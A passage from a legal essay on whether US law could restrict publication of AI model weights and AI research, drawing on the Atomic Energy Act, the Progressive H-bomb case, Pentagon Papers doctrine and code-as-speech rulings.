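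Zhang and Henderson also suggest that perhaps only the weights attributable to the nuclear information would be secret. This would be difficult to apply because a model usually spreads what it has learned across many weights that also serve other functions, so the developer can't isolate a bomb design and delete it.

### What the developer must know

Even if the weights incorporate Restricted Data, the developer breaks the law only if it has the required mental state. Zhang and Henderson think this might be easy to prove. As they read *Progressive*, the judge found the information potentially harmful and then assumed the publisher had reason to believe it was. They add that AI companies have predicted such dangers themselves. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to models posing real cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

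A general warning like this is weak evidence about a particular model. A company can expect future models to help weapon builders without having reason to believe that its current model contains a specific secret that someone will use against the United States. If prosecutors relied on such warnings, companies would also have a good reason to stop publishing them. A private notice from the Department of Energy about a particular model would be much stronger evidence, and a developer that released the model anyway would struggle to claim ignorance.

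Without a notice, the developer can't easily find out what is secret. Mark and Scher point out that the department keeps a running list of what it has declassified but can't publish an equally detailed list of what is still classified. Developers also can't assume that something is safe because it is on the internet, since Restricted Data that someone posts keeps that status until the government removes it from the category. The department's security rules have long discouraged its weapons experts from confirming or denying published designs. A company that trains a model on much of the web may therefore train it on Restricted Data without being able to recognize it.

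For these reasons, Zhang and Henderson overstate the risk when they see a "high chance" of liability for nuclear outputs that a model synthesizes from public sources. Much of the basic science is no longer Restricted Data, and a developer has a good defense if it tested its model carefully, found nothing and received no notice from the government. The government would have a better chance of getting an injunction after giving notice.

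### Testing models for nuclear knowledge

Testing a model for nuclear secrets requires someone who already knows them. When OpenAI tested its o1 model in 2024, it used questions about nuclear and radiological subjects but no classified information or Restricted Data. The company acknowledged that this limited its ability to assess some critical steps in developing a weapon. Its testers could measure how accurately the model answered questions about public nuclear science, but they couldn't reliably tell whether a plausible answer about weapon design was correct.

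In 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear arsenal. NNSA experts questioned Claude models in a secure environment to see whether the models would reveal dangerous information. The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list in a form they could share with the company's technical staff.

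Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that scans conversations and flags suspicious ones. In August 2025 the company reported that, in tests on synthetic conversations, the classifier caught about 95 percent of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Real users may disguise their questions better. The classifier also protects only models that Anthropic hosts, and anyone running an open-weight model could leave such a program out.

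President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security directed the Department of Energy to develop a more general system for quickly testing models for nuclear and radiological risks, using Restricted Data where necessary. It also directed the department to arrange the secure transfer of open-weight and proprietary models to its facilities. The memorandum did not make it illegal to release a model that had failed a test or had not been tested.

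A company that tests its model alone takes a legal risk. If its staff persuade the model to produce a real weapon secret, the transcript is Restricted Data, and a federal contractor could commit an offense by knowingly showing it to colleagues without clearances. The company might therefore avoid testing thoroughly. Zhang and Henderson recommend that the government set clear thresholds and tell developers how to evaluate their models. They worry particularly about smaller developers, who can't settle such questions informally with officials as the largest laboratories can. A promise not to prosecute companies that promptly report what they find would also help.

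### Biology, hacking and cryptography

The Act would not help the NSA suppress the code-breaking discoveries of 2026. Restricted Data must concern nuclear weapons, material or energy, and a general attack on encryption does not, even if the military uses the same encryption. The government might have a case if a discovery showed how to defeat the electronic lock on a nuclear warhead, since that would arguably be data about the "utilization" of an atomic weapon. But it could not suppress the general mathematics on that basis.

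Under the same limit, Restricted Data does not include instructions for making a virus more contagious or shutting down a power grid, no matter how many people could die if someone followed them. It is less clear whether the limit excludes information about radiological weapons. A "dirty bomb" spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, and the material could come from a hospital machine rather than a reactor or an enrichment plant. The government could argue that the device is still an atomic weapon because it uses energy from radioactive decay, but Congress was worried about a very different kind of bomb in 1946.

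States might try to cover the other subjects. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of certain large models liable for mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act might have overridden the nuclear part of such a law because the federal government may already control the whole field of nuclear information. That is plausible for a state law that restricts what people may publish, but less so for one that makes a company pay for harm it has caused. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a jury could award punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination, despite exclusive federal control of nuclear safety.

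### An Atomic Energy Act for AI research

Mark and Scher see the Act as a ready precedent for classifying sensitive AI research. As they describe it, Congress would authorize certain agencies to classify such research even if it was private, and researchers would publish their findings once the government had declassified them. They compare advances in algorithms to nuclear science and computer chips to the material for a bomb. They observe that only nine countries have nuclear weapons and that no terrorist group is publicly known to have one, though they concede that secrecy may have contributed only indirectly to this limited spread.

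The comparison is weakest on the starting conditions. In 1946 the government already held nearly all the sensitive information about atomic weapons, and Congress was deciding how much to release. In AI, universities and companies in many countries have already published most of the basic methods, and private firms own the newest ones. A law modeled on the Act would have to restrict a field that is already open to the public, including people American law can't reach.

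Physical barriers also reinforced nuclear secrecy, because someone who learns how to design a bomb still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the barriers to AI development are much lower and that people can share AI research from a personal computer. They give the example of Jack Teixeira, who pleaded guilty after classified documents about the war in Ukraine circulated in Discord chat rooms in 2023. The government can't always keep its own secrets off the internet, and it will have more trouble with research by people who never agreed to secrecy.

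It would also be hard to define which AI research is secret. Nuclear energy is a relatively clear subject, but even there the original definition covered too much, and the commission had to keep opening areas of research that it had no good reason to restrict. In 1957 Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, complained to Congress that outsiders dared publish only what they knew to be "stale." A law covering "all data concerning" the training of advanced models would be much worse, because the same improvement in training may help a model design a pathogen, translate a novel and find errors in a spreadsheet. Researchers would often have to wait for an official to tell them whether they could discuss ordinary work.

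Mark and Scher want an AI agency to act quickly, and they would exempt it from some of the usual federal rulemaking procedures. They calculate that approval to collect information from companies can take as long as 208 days. The commission's experience with private nuclear data is a reason to keep some public comment, even though speed matters in a field that changes this fast. When the commission published its draft rule in 1967, the New York City Bar Association pointed out that the Act did not address data created by people with no connection to the government, which was one of the objections the commission never managed to answer.

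Congress could find a better model in a proposal it heard in 1953. Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a committee of New York lawyers, suggested that atomic data should be "born free," meaning public unless it fell into a narrow category set by Congress, such as weapons, or the commission found a positive reason to keep it secret. A similar AI law might let a senior official restrict a particular finding, such as a working method for making a pandemic virus, by giving written reasons and going promptly before a judge. Most researchers would never need to ask permission. A researcher could, however, publish before the official acted. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring developers to report a few specified kinds of discovery and wait briefly before publishing them, but the waiting period would itself be a prior restraint.

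## Asking a court to forbid publication

If a developer refuses to withhold a model or research, the Justice Department can ask a federal judge for an injunction, a court order that would forbid publication. The judge can fine or jail anyone who disobeys. Under *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), people who violate an injunction usually can't defend themselves by showing that it was unconstitutional, because they should have obeyed it and appealed. A publisher prosecuted when there was no injunction can raise the First Amendment at trial.

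A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and, after a hearing, a preliminary injunction that lasts until the case ends. The government must normally show that it will probably win, that it will suffer irreparable harm without an order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor an order. The First Amendment requires a much stronger showing when the order would stop speech.

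### How the Supreme Court built the test

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court struck down the order against The Saturday Press by five votes to four. Chief Justice Hughes listed a few cases in which a restraint might be lawful: publication of the sailing dates of troopships, obstruction of military recruiting, obscenity, and incitement to violence or the overthrow of the government. A newspaper accusing officials of corruption fell into none of these categories, so the Court did not have to decide how grave or how certain a military danger must be to justify a restraint.

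That question became urgent 40 years later, when *The New York Times* began publishing stories based on the Pentagon Papers, a secret 7,000-page history of the Vietnam War, on June 13, 1971. The government sued two days later and got a temporary order against the *Times*, and *The Washington Post* then started its own series. Judge Murray Gurfein, a former intelligence officer, refused a longer injunction in New York, but the appeals court there sided with the government. *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint Since the Pentagon Papers* (Oakes, 1982) gives the view of one of the dissenting appeals judges. The government had warned of damage to relations with several countries, but the papers covered nothing after 1968, and the government conceded that it had overclassified some of them.

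The Supreme Court heard the case on June 26 and ruled for the newspapers on June 30, by six votes to three. In its joint opinion, the Court said little more than that the government had not overcome the "heavy presumption" against any prior restraint. Each of the nine Justices also wrote separately, and they disagreed about when an injunction would be lawful.

| Justices | When a court could forbid publication |
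|---|---|
| Black and Douglas | Never for news, in Black's view; Douglas also stressed that no statute barred this publication |
| Brennan | Only on proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea |
| Stewart and White | If disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people |
| Marshall | Not when Congress has considered giving the executive this power and declined |
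| Burger, Harlan and Blackmun (dissenting) | On a weaker showing; Harlan would have largely deferred to the cabinet secretary responsible |

Lawyers usually treat Stewart's formula as the test. The three dissenters would have accepted a weaker showing, so a government that satisfied Stewart and White would have had five votes. White may also have left room for injunctions authorized by Congress. In the opinions reprinted by Open Casebook, he limited his objection to cases without "express and appropriately limited congressional authorization." He also warned that the government could still prosecute the newspapers after being denied an injunction.

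*Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976) concerned a murder trial rather than national security. After a man killed six members of a family in a town of about 850 people, a state judge barred the press from reporting his confessions before the trial. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the order. Chief Justice Burger considered whether other measures could protect the trial and how well the order would work. He doubted that it would help much in a town where rumors would spread anyway. A government seeking an injunction should therefore expect to show that the order would prevent the harm and that nothing milder would.

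Burger also used a formula that Judge Learned Hand had devised in a case about prosecuting Communist leaders. The court asks whether the gravity of the harm, "discounted by its improbability," justifies the restriction, which in effect means multiplying the size of the harm by its probability. A one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths then counts the same as the certain loss of 100 lives. Under Stewart's formula, a one-in-10,000 chance of harm would not justify a restriction, no matter how many people might die.

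Oakes considers Hand's formula a danger to free speech because it is vague and encourages judges to speculate about the future. Hand developed it for cases about punishing speech after the fact, not for prior restraint. Burger did not use it to uphold a restraint, and three Justices in *Nebraska Press*, including Stewart, repeated the stricter formula for military secrets. The Supreme Court has never explained how the two formulas relate. The choice between them could decide a case about AI, because many of the feared harms are enormous but improbable.

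### Morland's article and the government's lawsuit

During the Pentagon Papers argument, the *Times*'s lawyer, Alexander Bickel, suggested that he would accept a ban on publishing information about the hydrogen bomb. Eight years later, the government sued to stop the publication of an article on that subject.

In 1978 Erwin Knoll and Samuel Day, the editors of *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about the secrecy surrounding nuclear weapons. Morland had an economics degree and had taken five college courses in physics and chemistry. He spent six months reading published sources, visiting weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission and interviewing employees, and he usually told them what he was doing. He had no security clearance and no access to classified weapons documents, although someone may have let classified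 facts slip. His article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It," explained how a hydrogen bomb works. He and Day hoped that making the weapons less mysterious would start a public debate about them.

According to the trial judge's opinion and findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the department received the article on February 27, 1979, with a letter from Day asking it to check the technical details. On March 1 its general counsel telephoned the magazine to ask it not to publish. The next day an assistant secretary offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could be published. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer answered that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order.

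The government sued on March 8. The only federal judge in Madison, where the magazine had its offices, stepped aside because he was a friend of the magazine. Robert Warren of Milwaukee took the case and issued a temporary restraining order on March 9. Both sides asked for more time, so he held the main hearing on March 26.

The evidence came in affidavits, which are sworn written statements, so neither side could cross-examine the other's experts. The secretaries of state and defense stated that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread to more countries. Hans Bethe, the Nobel laureate whose article the government had cut in 1950, swore that the design was not in the public literature. He did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programs knew it.

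For the defense, Theodore Postol of Argonne National Laboratory swore that any competent physicist could derive the information from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Ray Kidder of Lawrence Livermore, a government weapons laboratory, also disputed the government's claims, giving the defense an expert with direct knowledge of weapon design.

The court kept the most important affidavits secret. The magazine's lawyers obtained clearances to read them, but Morland and the editors refused clearances because they would have had to sign agreements restricting what they published, so their lawyers could not tell them what the secret evidence contained. Someone had suggested appointing a panel of experts to advise the court, but Warren thought this would only add more opinions.

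### Judge Warren's reasoning

Warren first held that the Atomic Energy Act applied. He found that its ban on communicating Restricted Data covered printing it in a magazine, and that its terms were not too vague to enforce. He rejected the magazine's argument that its facts were already public, because the article contained concepts he could not find in the public literature. He also thought that choosing and combining scattered facts took skill, and gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had worked out the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

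Warren thought only that the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster by sparing it some dead ends. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and many talented scientists. He noted that French physicists studying chain reactions in the late 1930s overlooked that each round of fission sets off another, and that others took about a year to notice. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979. Warren accepted that others might get it eventually, but he thought delay could matter a great deal with such a weapon.

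He then had to reconcile this with Supreme Court precedent. He reasoned that because a nuclear war could begin without warning, publishing the technical details was like publishing troop movements in wartime. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those documents were historical, the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment, and no specific statute like the Atomic Energy Act had applied to them. He also concluded that he could have issued the injunction without the Act.

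The judge seems to have decided the matter on what he called the "disparity of risk." Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct the mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war, which nobody could reverse. He added that the public did not need technical details to debate nuclear secrecy.

Warren still hoped to avoid a ruling. The Federation of American Scientists had urged the two sides to settle and had warned that other technologies, such as genetic engineering, might cause similar disputes. Warren offered to appoint two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge to discuss the disputed passages with the parties and report in 10 days. *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* reports that this last plea for a voluntary solution failed. Warren granted the preliminary injunction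 and signed formal findings on March 28.

### How the case collapsed

The injunction began to look ineffective within weeks. On April 25 a group of Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government had given away information by tacitly confirming that Morland's design was roughly right. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers published it, according to *United States v. Progressive, Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University.

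Meanwhile, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union had found a detailed government report on hydrogen bombs on the library shelves at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction because anyone could have read the report. On June 15 he refused, reasoning that the government had declassified the report by accident and that this did not put it in the public domain. The government also classified his opinion, and MTSU reports that the defendants did not get permission to read it.

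The magazine appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. The court declined to speed up the case because the magazine's lawyers had given up their right to a quick appeal. Morland and the editors learned of this waiver only from the court. During the appeal the government added the argument that the First Amendment did not protect "technical data" at all, but the court never ruled on it.

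Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, ended the dispute. On August 27 he wrote to Senator Charles Percy, describing how much he had deduced from public sources and including a design of his own. He had not seen Morland's article. Hansen sent copies of the letter to several newspapers, and in September the government obtained a temporary order against one of them, the student newspaper *The Daily Californian*. On September 16 another paper, the Madison *Press Connection*, printed the letter.

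The government then dropped both cases. The October 1 order of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) consists of the word "dismissed." After about six months under court order, The Progressive ran Morland's article as its November cover story. A month later Morland published corrections, based partly on the Los Alamos report and Hansen's letter. The Justice Department announced in September 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone over either case.

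### What the ruling is worth

*Progressive* is a district court decision, so it does not bind any other judge, even in the same district. Warren was only predicting who would win at trial, and no appeals court reviewed his reasoning. MTSU says the Seventh Circuit vacated the injunction, though the published order records only a dismissal. Zhang and Henderson use the case to predict how courts might treat AI models, but they also describe it as non-binding.

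Serious arguments still support the ruling. Congress had expressly authorized injunctions in the Atomic Energy Act, which gave Warren the kind of authority Justice White had found missing in 1971. The government wanted to delete some technical passages and would have let Morland publish the rest, including his argument that the secrecy was futile. Many people who normally defended the press also thought Warren was right about the danger. *The Washington Post*, which had fought the government over the Pentagon Papers, urged *The Progressive* not to publish. Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked those papers, told Morland that bomb designs should stay secret.

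Critics' best argument rests on Warren's own findings. Oakes points out that Warren found only that the article "could" help another country, while Stewart's test requires that harm will surely follow. It is also hard to call the harm immediate, because any country that used the article would still have needed years to build the bomb. Bennett (1980), in *The Broadening Of The Pentagon Papers Standard*, called Warren's reasoning an impermissible misapplication of the national security exception.

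Critics also object to how the government and the court handled the case. Warren decided a dispute among experts without hearing any of them testify, and the people he barred from publishing could not see much of the evidence. In *‘Born Classified’*, a column published three days before the main hearing, the press lawyer Goodale (1979) called the born-secret doctrine a unique theory for an injunction against the press.

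Later events do not settle who was right. Hansen's letter shows that the injunction could not have kept the secret for long, but Warren did not know about Hansen in March. Whether any country has developed a hydrogen bomb since 1979 is disputed, and nobody has shown that Morland's article helped one do so.

Under the law at the time, Oakes's argument is stronger than Warren's. The only defense of Warren's position is that courts should accept a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is extreme. *Nebraska Press* offers some support for that view, but Warren did not rely on it, and the Supreme Court has never used that reasoning to uphold an injunction on national security grounds.

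### Injunctions in other cases

The government has had more success against people who promised to keep secrets. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer who was writing a book about the agency. The court limited the injunction to classified information and relied heavily on his secrecy agreement. The CIA objected first to 339 passages and then to 168, which his publisher left out. When the case returned to the appeals court, the judges did not require the government to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, because they thought Marchetti had given up that protection by signing the agreement. An AI researcher with a clearance could face the same argument over what she learned from the government, but not over research she did independently.

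Even a signed agreement does not guarantee an injunction. In June 2020 the Justice Department tried to stop the publication of a memoir by John Bolton, a former national security adviser who had not waited for final approval from government reviewers. Judge Royce Lamberth thought the government would probably prove that Bolton had broken his agreements. But he refused an injunction because the publisher had already shipped more than 200,000 copies and an order could no longer prevent the harm. The government dropped the lawsuit a year later.

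The case most like a dispute over an AI finding concerned flaws in Boston's transit fare cards, not national security. In August 2008 the transit authority obtained a temporary order preventing three MIT students from presenting the flaws at a hacker conference, but the organizers had already given attendees the slides. Another judge let the order lapse after 10 days, finding that the computer-crime statute the authority relied on probably did not cover a talk.

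More recently, a federal judge in Washington barred Gun Owners of America, an advocacy group, from sharing records it had received from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives in a public-records lawsuit. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2025) and 25 news and media organizations asked the appeals court to reverse the order, which they say the judge issued without considering the First Amendment. When they filed their brief on November 13, 2025, the court had not scheduled argument. Earlier that year, the same appeals court held that a judge could not make another group return or destroy records that the Park Police had released by mistake. The gun case concerns the government's own files, so an AI company could learn little from it about private research, but it shows that judges still sometimes forbid publication.

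The government is not known to have asked for an injunction against an AI developer.

### What the government would have to prove about AI

The government needs a legal basis for its lawsuit before the strength of its evidence matters. It can use the Atomic Energy Act for nuclear information, but no statute expressly authorizes an injunction against publishing an attack on a cipher, or the weights of a model that is good at hacking, inside the United States. The Espionage Act creates crimes and does not mention injunctions. Oakes finds it hard to see how a court could read a power to issue them into the Act, and Congress rejected a press-censorship provision when it passed the Act in 1917.

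The government could fall back on Warren's view that a grave enough danger justifies an injunction even without a statute. Stewart's opinion can be read to support this view, but several other Justices in 1971 treated the lack of a statute as a strong reason to refuse an injunction. The government's lawyers would much prefer to rely on a contract the developer had broken or a new law written for this purpose.

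The government would need to identify a specific harm, not just say that a model is dangerous or that code-breaking threatens national security. To block publication of a code-breaking finding, it should be able to name the cipher, the systems that depend on it and what an attacker could do with the published method. To block the release of model weights, it would need to identify a harmful task that the model makes possible and show that people could not already do it with other models, textbooks or search engines. Warren made a similar comparison when he asked what Morland's article added to the public literature.

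Good evidence about weights might come from an experiment in which some volunteers attempt a harmless version of the task with the model and others attempt it without. If both groups did about equally well, the government would have a weak case. If the group with the model did far better, the government would have shown that the model helps people do the task, but not that anyone will use it for harm.

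**Likelihood and speed.** An attack on encryption could meet this requirement if it ran on ordinary computers and nobody could replace the cipher for months. Criminals could start using it within days of publication. Some of the damage could also be irreparable, because foreign intelligence services have presumably recorded encrypted messages to read later, and no repair could make those messages secret again.

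Judging by the public evidence, the discoveries of 2026 would be harder to fit into the test. Officials and the companies played down any immediate threat, and a defendant would quote them to the judge. The government could reply that there was no immediate threat because the companies had kept their methods secret, but it would then have to prove how quickly an attack would follow publication. If the attack still required enormous computing power, as VandeHei's account suggests, only a few governments and companies could carry it out.

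An injunction may not prevent disclosure, because it binds only the people the government has sued, their agents and anyone who knowingly helps them. An outsider like Hansen could still publish, as could a rival company or foreign university that reaches the same result independently. Even so, the judge might reasonably ask whether a few months' delay would give users time to switch to safer encryption.

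Here the government has a better argument about weights than about findings. Before an open-weight release, a single company may hold the only copies, and an outsider cannot reproduce a large model from an idea alone. An injunction would stop that release unless someone stole the files. But judges would find it hard to write a narrow order. Warren could identify the passages he wanted removed from Morland's article. Since a developer usually can't isolate one dangerous ability in the weights, the order might have to block the whole model, including its harmless uses.

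A lawsuit and its evidence could also cause some of the harm the government wants to prevent. Suing to stop a paper on a named cipher would reveal that officials believed the attack worked. Other mathematicians would then know to look for an attack on that cipher, much as the *Progressive* lawsuit confirmed Morland's design. The government could ask to file everything in secret, but the defendant would need cleared lawyers and experts, and the public could not judge whether the restraint was justified.

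### Harm that depends on other people's choices

A published finding or model usually does harm only if someone else misuses it. Suppose a company plans to release weights that could help a novice make a dangerous virus. For that release to cause harm, someone would have to download the model, get past its safeguards, obtain materials, do the laboratory work correctly and release the virus. If each step had an even chance, all five would happen about 3 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but having so many uncertain steps makes it difficult to prove that disclosure will "surely" cause a disaster.

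The Supreme Court has also been reluctant to restrict speech because of what listeners may do later. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it said the government may not ban speech merely because it makes a future crime more likely. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), it refused to punish a radio host for broadcasting an illegally recorded call about a public issue, reasoning in part that it would be remarkable to silence a law-abiding person to deter someone else's crime. Neither case concerned weapons, and the Court in *Bartnicki* decided only the dispute before it. Still, a developer could cite both against an injunction based on possible misuse.

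A supporter of suppression can reasonably reply that the harm in *Near*'s troopship example also depends on someone else's choice, because an enemy captain has to read the sailing date and decide to attack. Hughes evidently thought that this choice did not matter, presumably because a wartime enemy was certain to want to attack and had submarines ready. On this reasoning, the government should have to show that a capable attacker is waiting for the information it lacks, rather than prove that publication causes harm all by itself.

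This fits some AI cases better than others. Criminal groups and intelligence services already attack computer systems every day, so they would probably use a working attack on a common cipher. There is much less evidence that people with a laboratory and the intention to cause a pandemic are waiting for a particular model. The government might have intelligence about such a group, and that would strengthen its case far more than a general warning about terrorism.

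Supporters can also argue that somebody will almost certainly try to misuse a widely downloaded model, even if no individual user is likely to. If a million people download it and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of trying, about 10 will try, and the chance that nobody will is less than one in 10,000. However, most attempts might fail, and the developer can challenge the estimate for each user, which nobody can reliably measure. The same argument would also count against publishing a chemistry textbook, since a similar calculation would show that somebody will misuse it.

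AI may also shorten the chain of events between release and harm. Someone who downloads a capable model can tell it to find a target and write the code, without first learning to hack as the reader of a book on hacking must. The user still makes the initial decision, but fewer later steps depend on human skill. For a cyberattack, this could cut the time from months to hours. It would make less difference for a biological weapon as long as the attacker still needed materials and laboratory work.

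The supporter's remaining argument is Warren's disparity of risk. A court can lift an order that wrongly delays a model, but it can't recall the weights after release. That is a strong reason to act before release if the danger is well established. It can't replace evidence of the danger, because a judge could then justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough catastrophe. Oakes made this criticism of *Progressive* in 1982, predicting that courts using its test would always favor restraint when the potential disaster was large. He expected the question to return with genetic engineering and biological warfare.

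The government would probably have its best chance with a short order. It might ask a judge to delay a paper for 60 days while banks and hospitals replace a broken cipher, but let the authors announce immediately that the cipher is unsafe. This would leave attackers less time to exploit the flaw and would restrict the researchers much less than an indefinite ban. The judge would still need a legal basis for the order, and Justice Brennan would have required full proof of the danger even for a brief delay. But judges issued temporary orders against *The New York Times* in 1971, *The Progressive* in 1979 and the MIT students in 2008 before fully examining the evidence.

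## Deciding whether model weights are protected speech

A developer who invokes the First Amendment must first show that it covers what the government wants to suppress. That is easy for a research paper and usually possible for source code. No court has ruled on whether model weights are protected, and legal scholars disagree. The answer affects how much the government has to prove, although a judge may be able to decide a case without settling the question.

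### Papers, proofs and explanations

A paper describing an attack on a cipher, a mathematical proof and a lecture on a training method are all speech, even if few people can follow the notation. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic research but suggest that research in a commercial setting might get less protection. That seems doubtful, because the "commercial speech" to which the Supreme Court gives less protection is mainly advertising, and a company's paper on cryptography doesn't propose a sale.

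It also shouldn't matter that an AI model found the result. Researchers who put their names to a model's proof are themselves publicly claiming that it is correct.

Speech can still be illegal. Paradis (2024) points out in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that appeals courts have given the government considerable room to punish people who distribute instructions for tax evasion, drug manufacture or murder for hire.

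### Encryption code in the 1990s

In the early 1990s, American export rules put encryption software on the same list as weapons. Officials treated posting it on the internet as an export that required a license. Three people challenged the rules in court.

In 1994, an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that included printed source code for several ciphers. The department answered that it had no authority over the book. When Karn asked about a floppy disk containing the same source code, the department told him he would need a license. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge in Washington assumed that the code was speech but ruled for the government. He applied intermediate scrutiny because the rules targeted what the disk could do on a computer, not the ideas in it. An appeals court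 sent the case back in 1997, after President Clinton had moved most encryption exports to the Commerce Department. No higher court ever endorsed the judge's reasoning, so the decision has little authority now.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. The State Department at first required licenses for both. A federal judge in San Francisco held that the source code was speech, and suggested that object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, was speech too.

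In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with Bernstein that his source code was protected speech. They compared a cryptographer's use of source code to a mathematician's use of equations and relied on evidence that people in the field used it to test and exchange ideas. They also found that the licensing rules lacked procedural safeguards. The dissenting judge saw encryption source code as a tool for building a machine. The panel expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence of how people used it to communicate, although Mark and Scher read the decision as denying object code protection.

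The panel's opinion no longer has legal force. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing took place. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. A judge there can use the panel's reasoning but does not have to follow it.

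Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They thought courts should consider a program's practical function only when deciding whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it, and they chose intermediate scrutiny as the test. They returned the case to the trial court without deciding whether the export rules that restricted Junger's posting were valid. *Junger* still binds federal judges in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

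Orin Kerr, a law professor, objected that *Junger*'s reasoning would protect nearly everything. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand it to someone, and robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery. If an object becomes speech because it conveys information about itself, he argued, the law can no longer distinguish speech from conduct.

### A program for unlocking DVDs

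*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is the most useful of these cases for a government lawyer. Eric Corley published a hacker magazine and posted DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs, on its website. Film studios sued under a 1998 copyright law that bans distributing such tools. The trial judge ordered Corley to stop posting the program or linking to it, and the Second Circuit upheld the order.

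The appeals court agreed that DeCSS was speech because a programmer could learn from reading it. It observed that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would be as much a novel as one in English. But it held that the copyright law applied to DeCSS because the program could make a computer unlock a disc, regardless of what a reader could learn from it. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which the law passed. It did not apply Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case, although Corley was under an order forbidding publication. *Corley* remains binding in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

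The same court had drawn a related distinction a year earlier in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*. The defendants sold software that generated instructions to buy and sell currency contracts, and encouraged customers to follow them mechanically. The court held that this use of the software was not speech because it bypassed the customer's own judgment. In *Corley* it added that commands sent to a computer are never speech in the constitutional sense, while code that one programmer sends to another usually is. Whether a file counts as speech can therefore depend on who receives it and why.

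### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making guns with a 3D printer. In 2012 and 2013 it posted files that included a plastic pistol called the Liberator, and people downloaded them millions of times. The State Department objected under its export rules, and the company sued in 2015. The Fifth Circuit cited national security in refusing to let the company repost the files while the case continued, and did not decide the speech question. In 2018 the department settled and agreed to allow publication. Several states then sued to block the settlement.

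New Jersey went further in November 2018 by making it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed challenged the law, and the parties spent years arguing over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled for the state in an opinion that Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) reprints.

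The Third Circuit agreed that code can be speech but held that courts may not assume it is, because code is "inherently functional." Anyone claiming protection must show that the law restricts a use of the code that communicates ideas. Judges should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what it communicates, if anything. The court adopted Kerr's criticism and rejected *Junger*'s comparison with a musical score, since playing music is always expressive and running a program often is not. It noted that coders' freedom of expression doesn't automatically invalidate laws against distributing ransomware.

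Defense Distributed lost because its complaint was vague. The complaint grouped design files and printer-ready files with plain text about gun laws, and did not explain what each type did or what it communicated. The trial judge had invited the company to add these details, but it declined. The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether files for printing a gun are speech.

In August 2026 Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the Third Circuit considered the code's function at the wrong stage. If function can keep code outside the First Amendment altogether, a publisher may lose before the government has justified anything, and someone with an unfamiliar technology may need expert evidence just to begin a challenge. The criticism is fair, and this burden would hurt a lone researcher more than a large AI company. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New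 Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, reported in September that the Court had ordered the state to answer the petition. The Court could still refuse the case, or take it only to settle the dispute between Texas and New Jersey. A federal judge in Florida has already adopted the Third Circuit's test.

### Numbers that nobody can read

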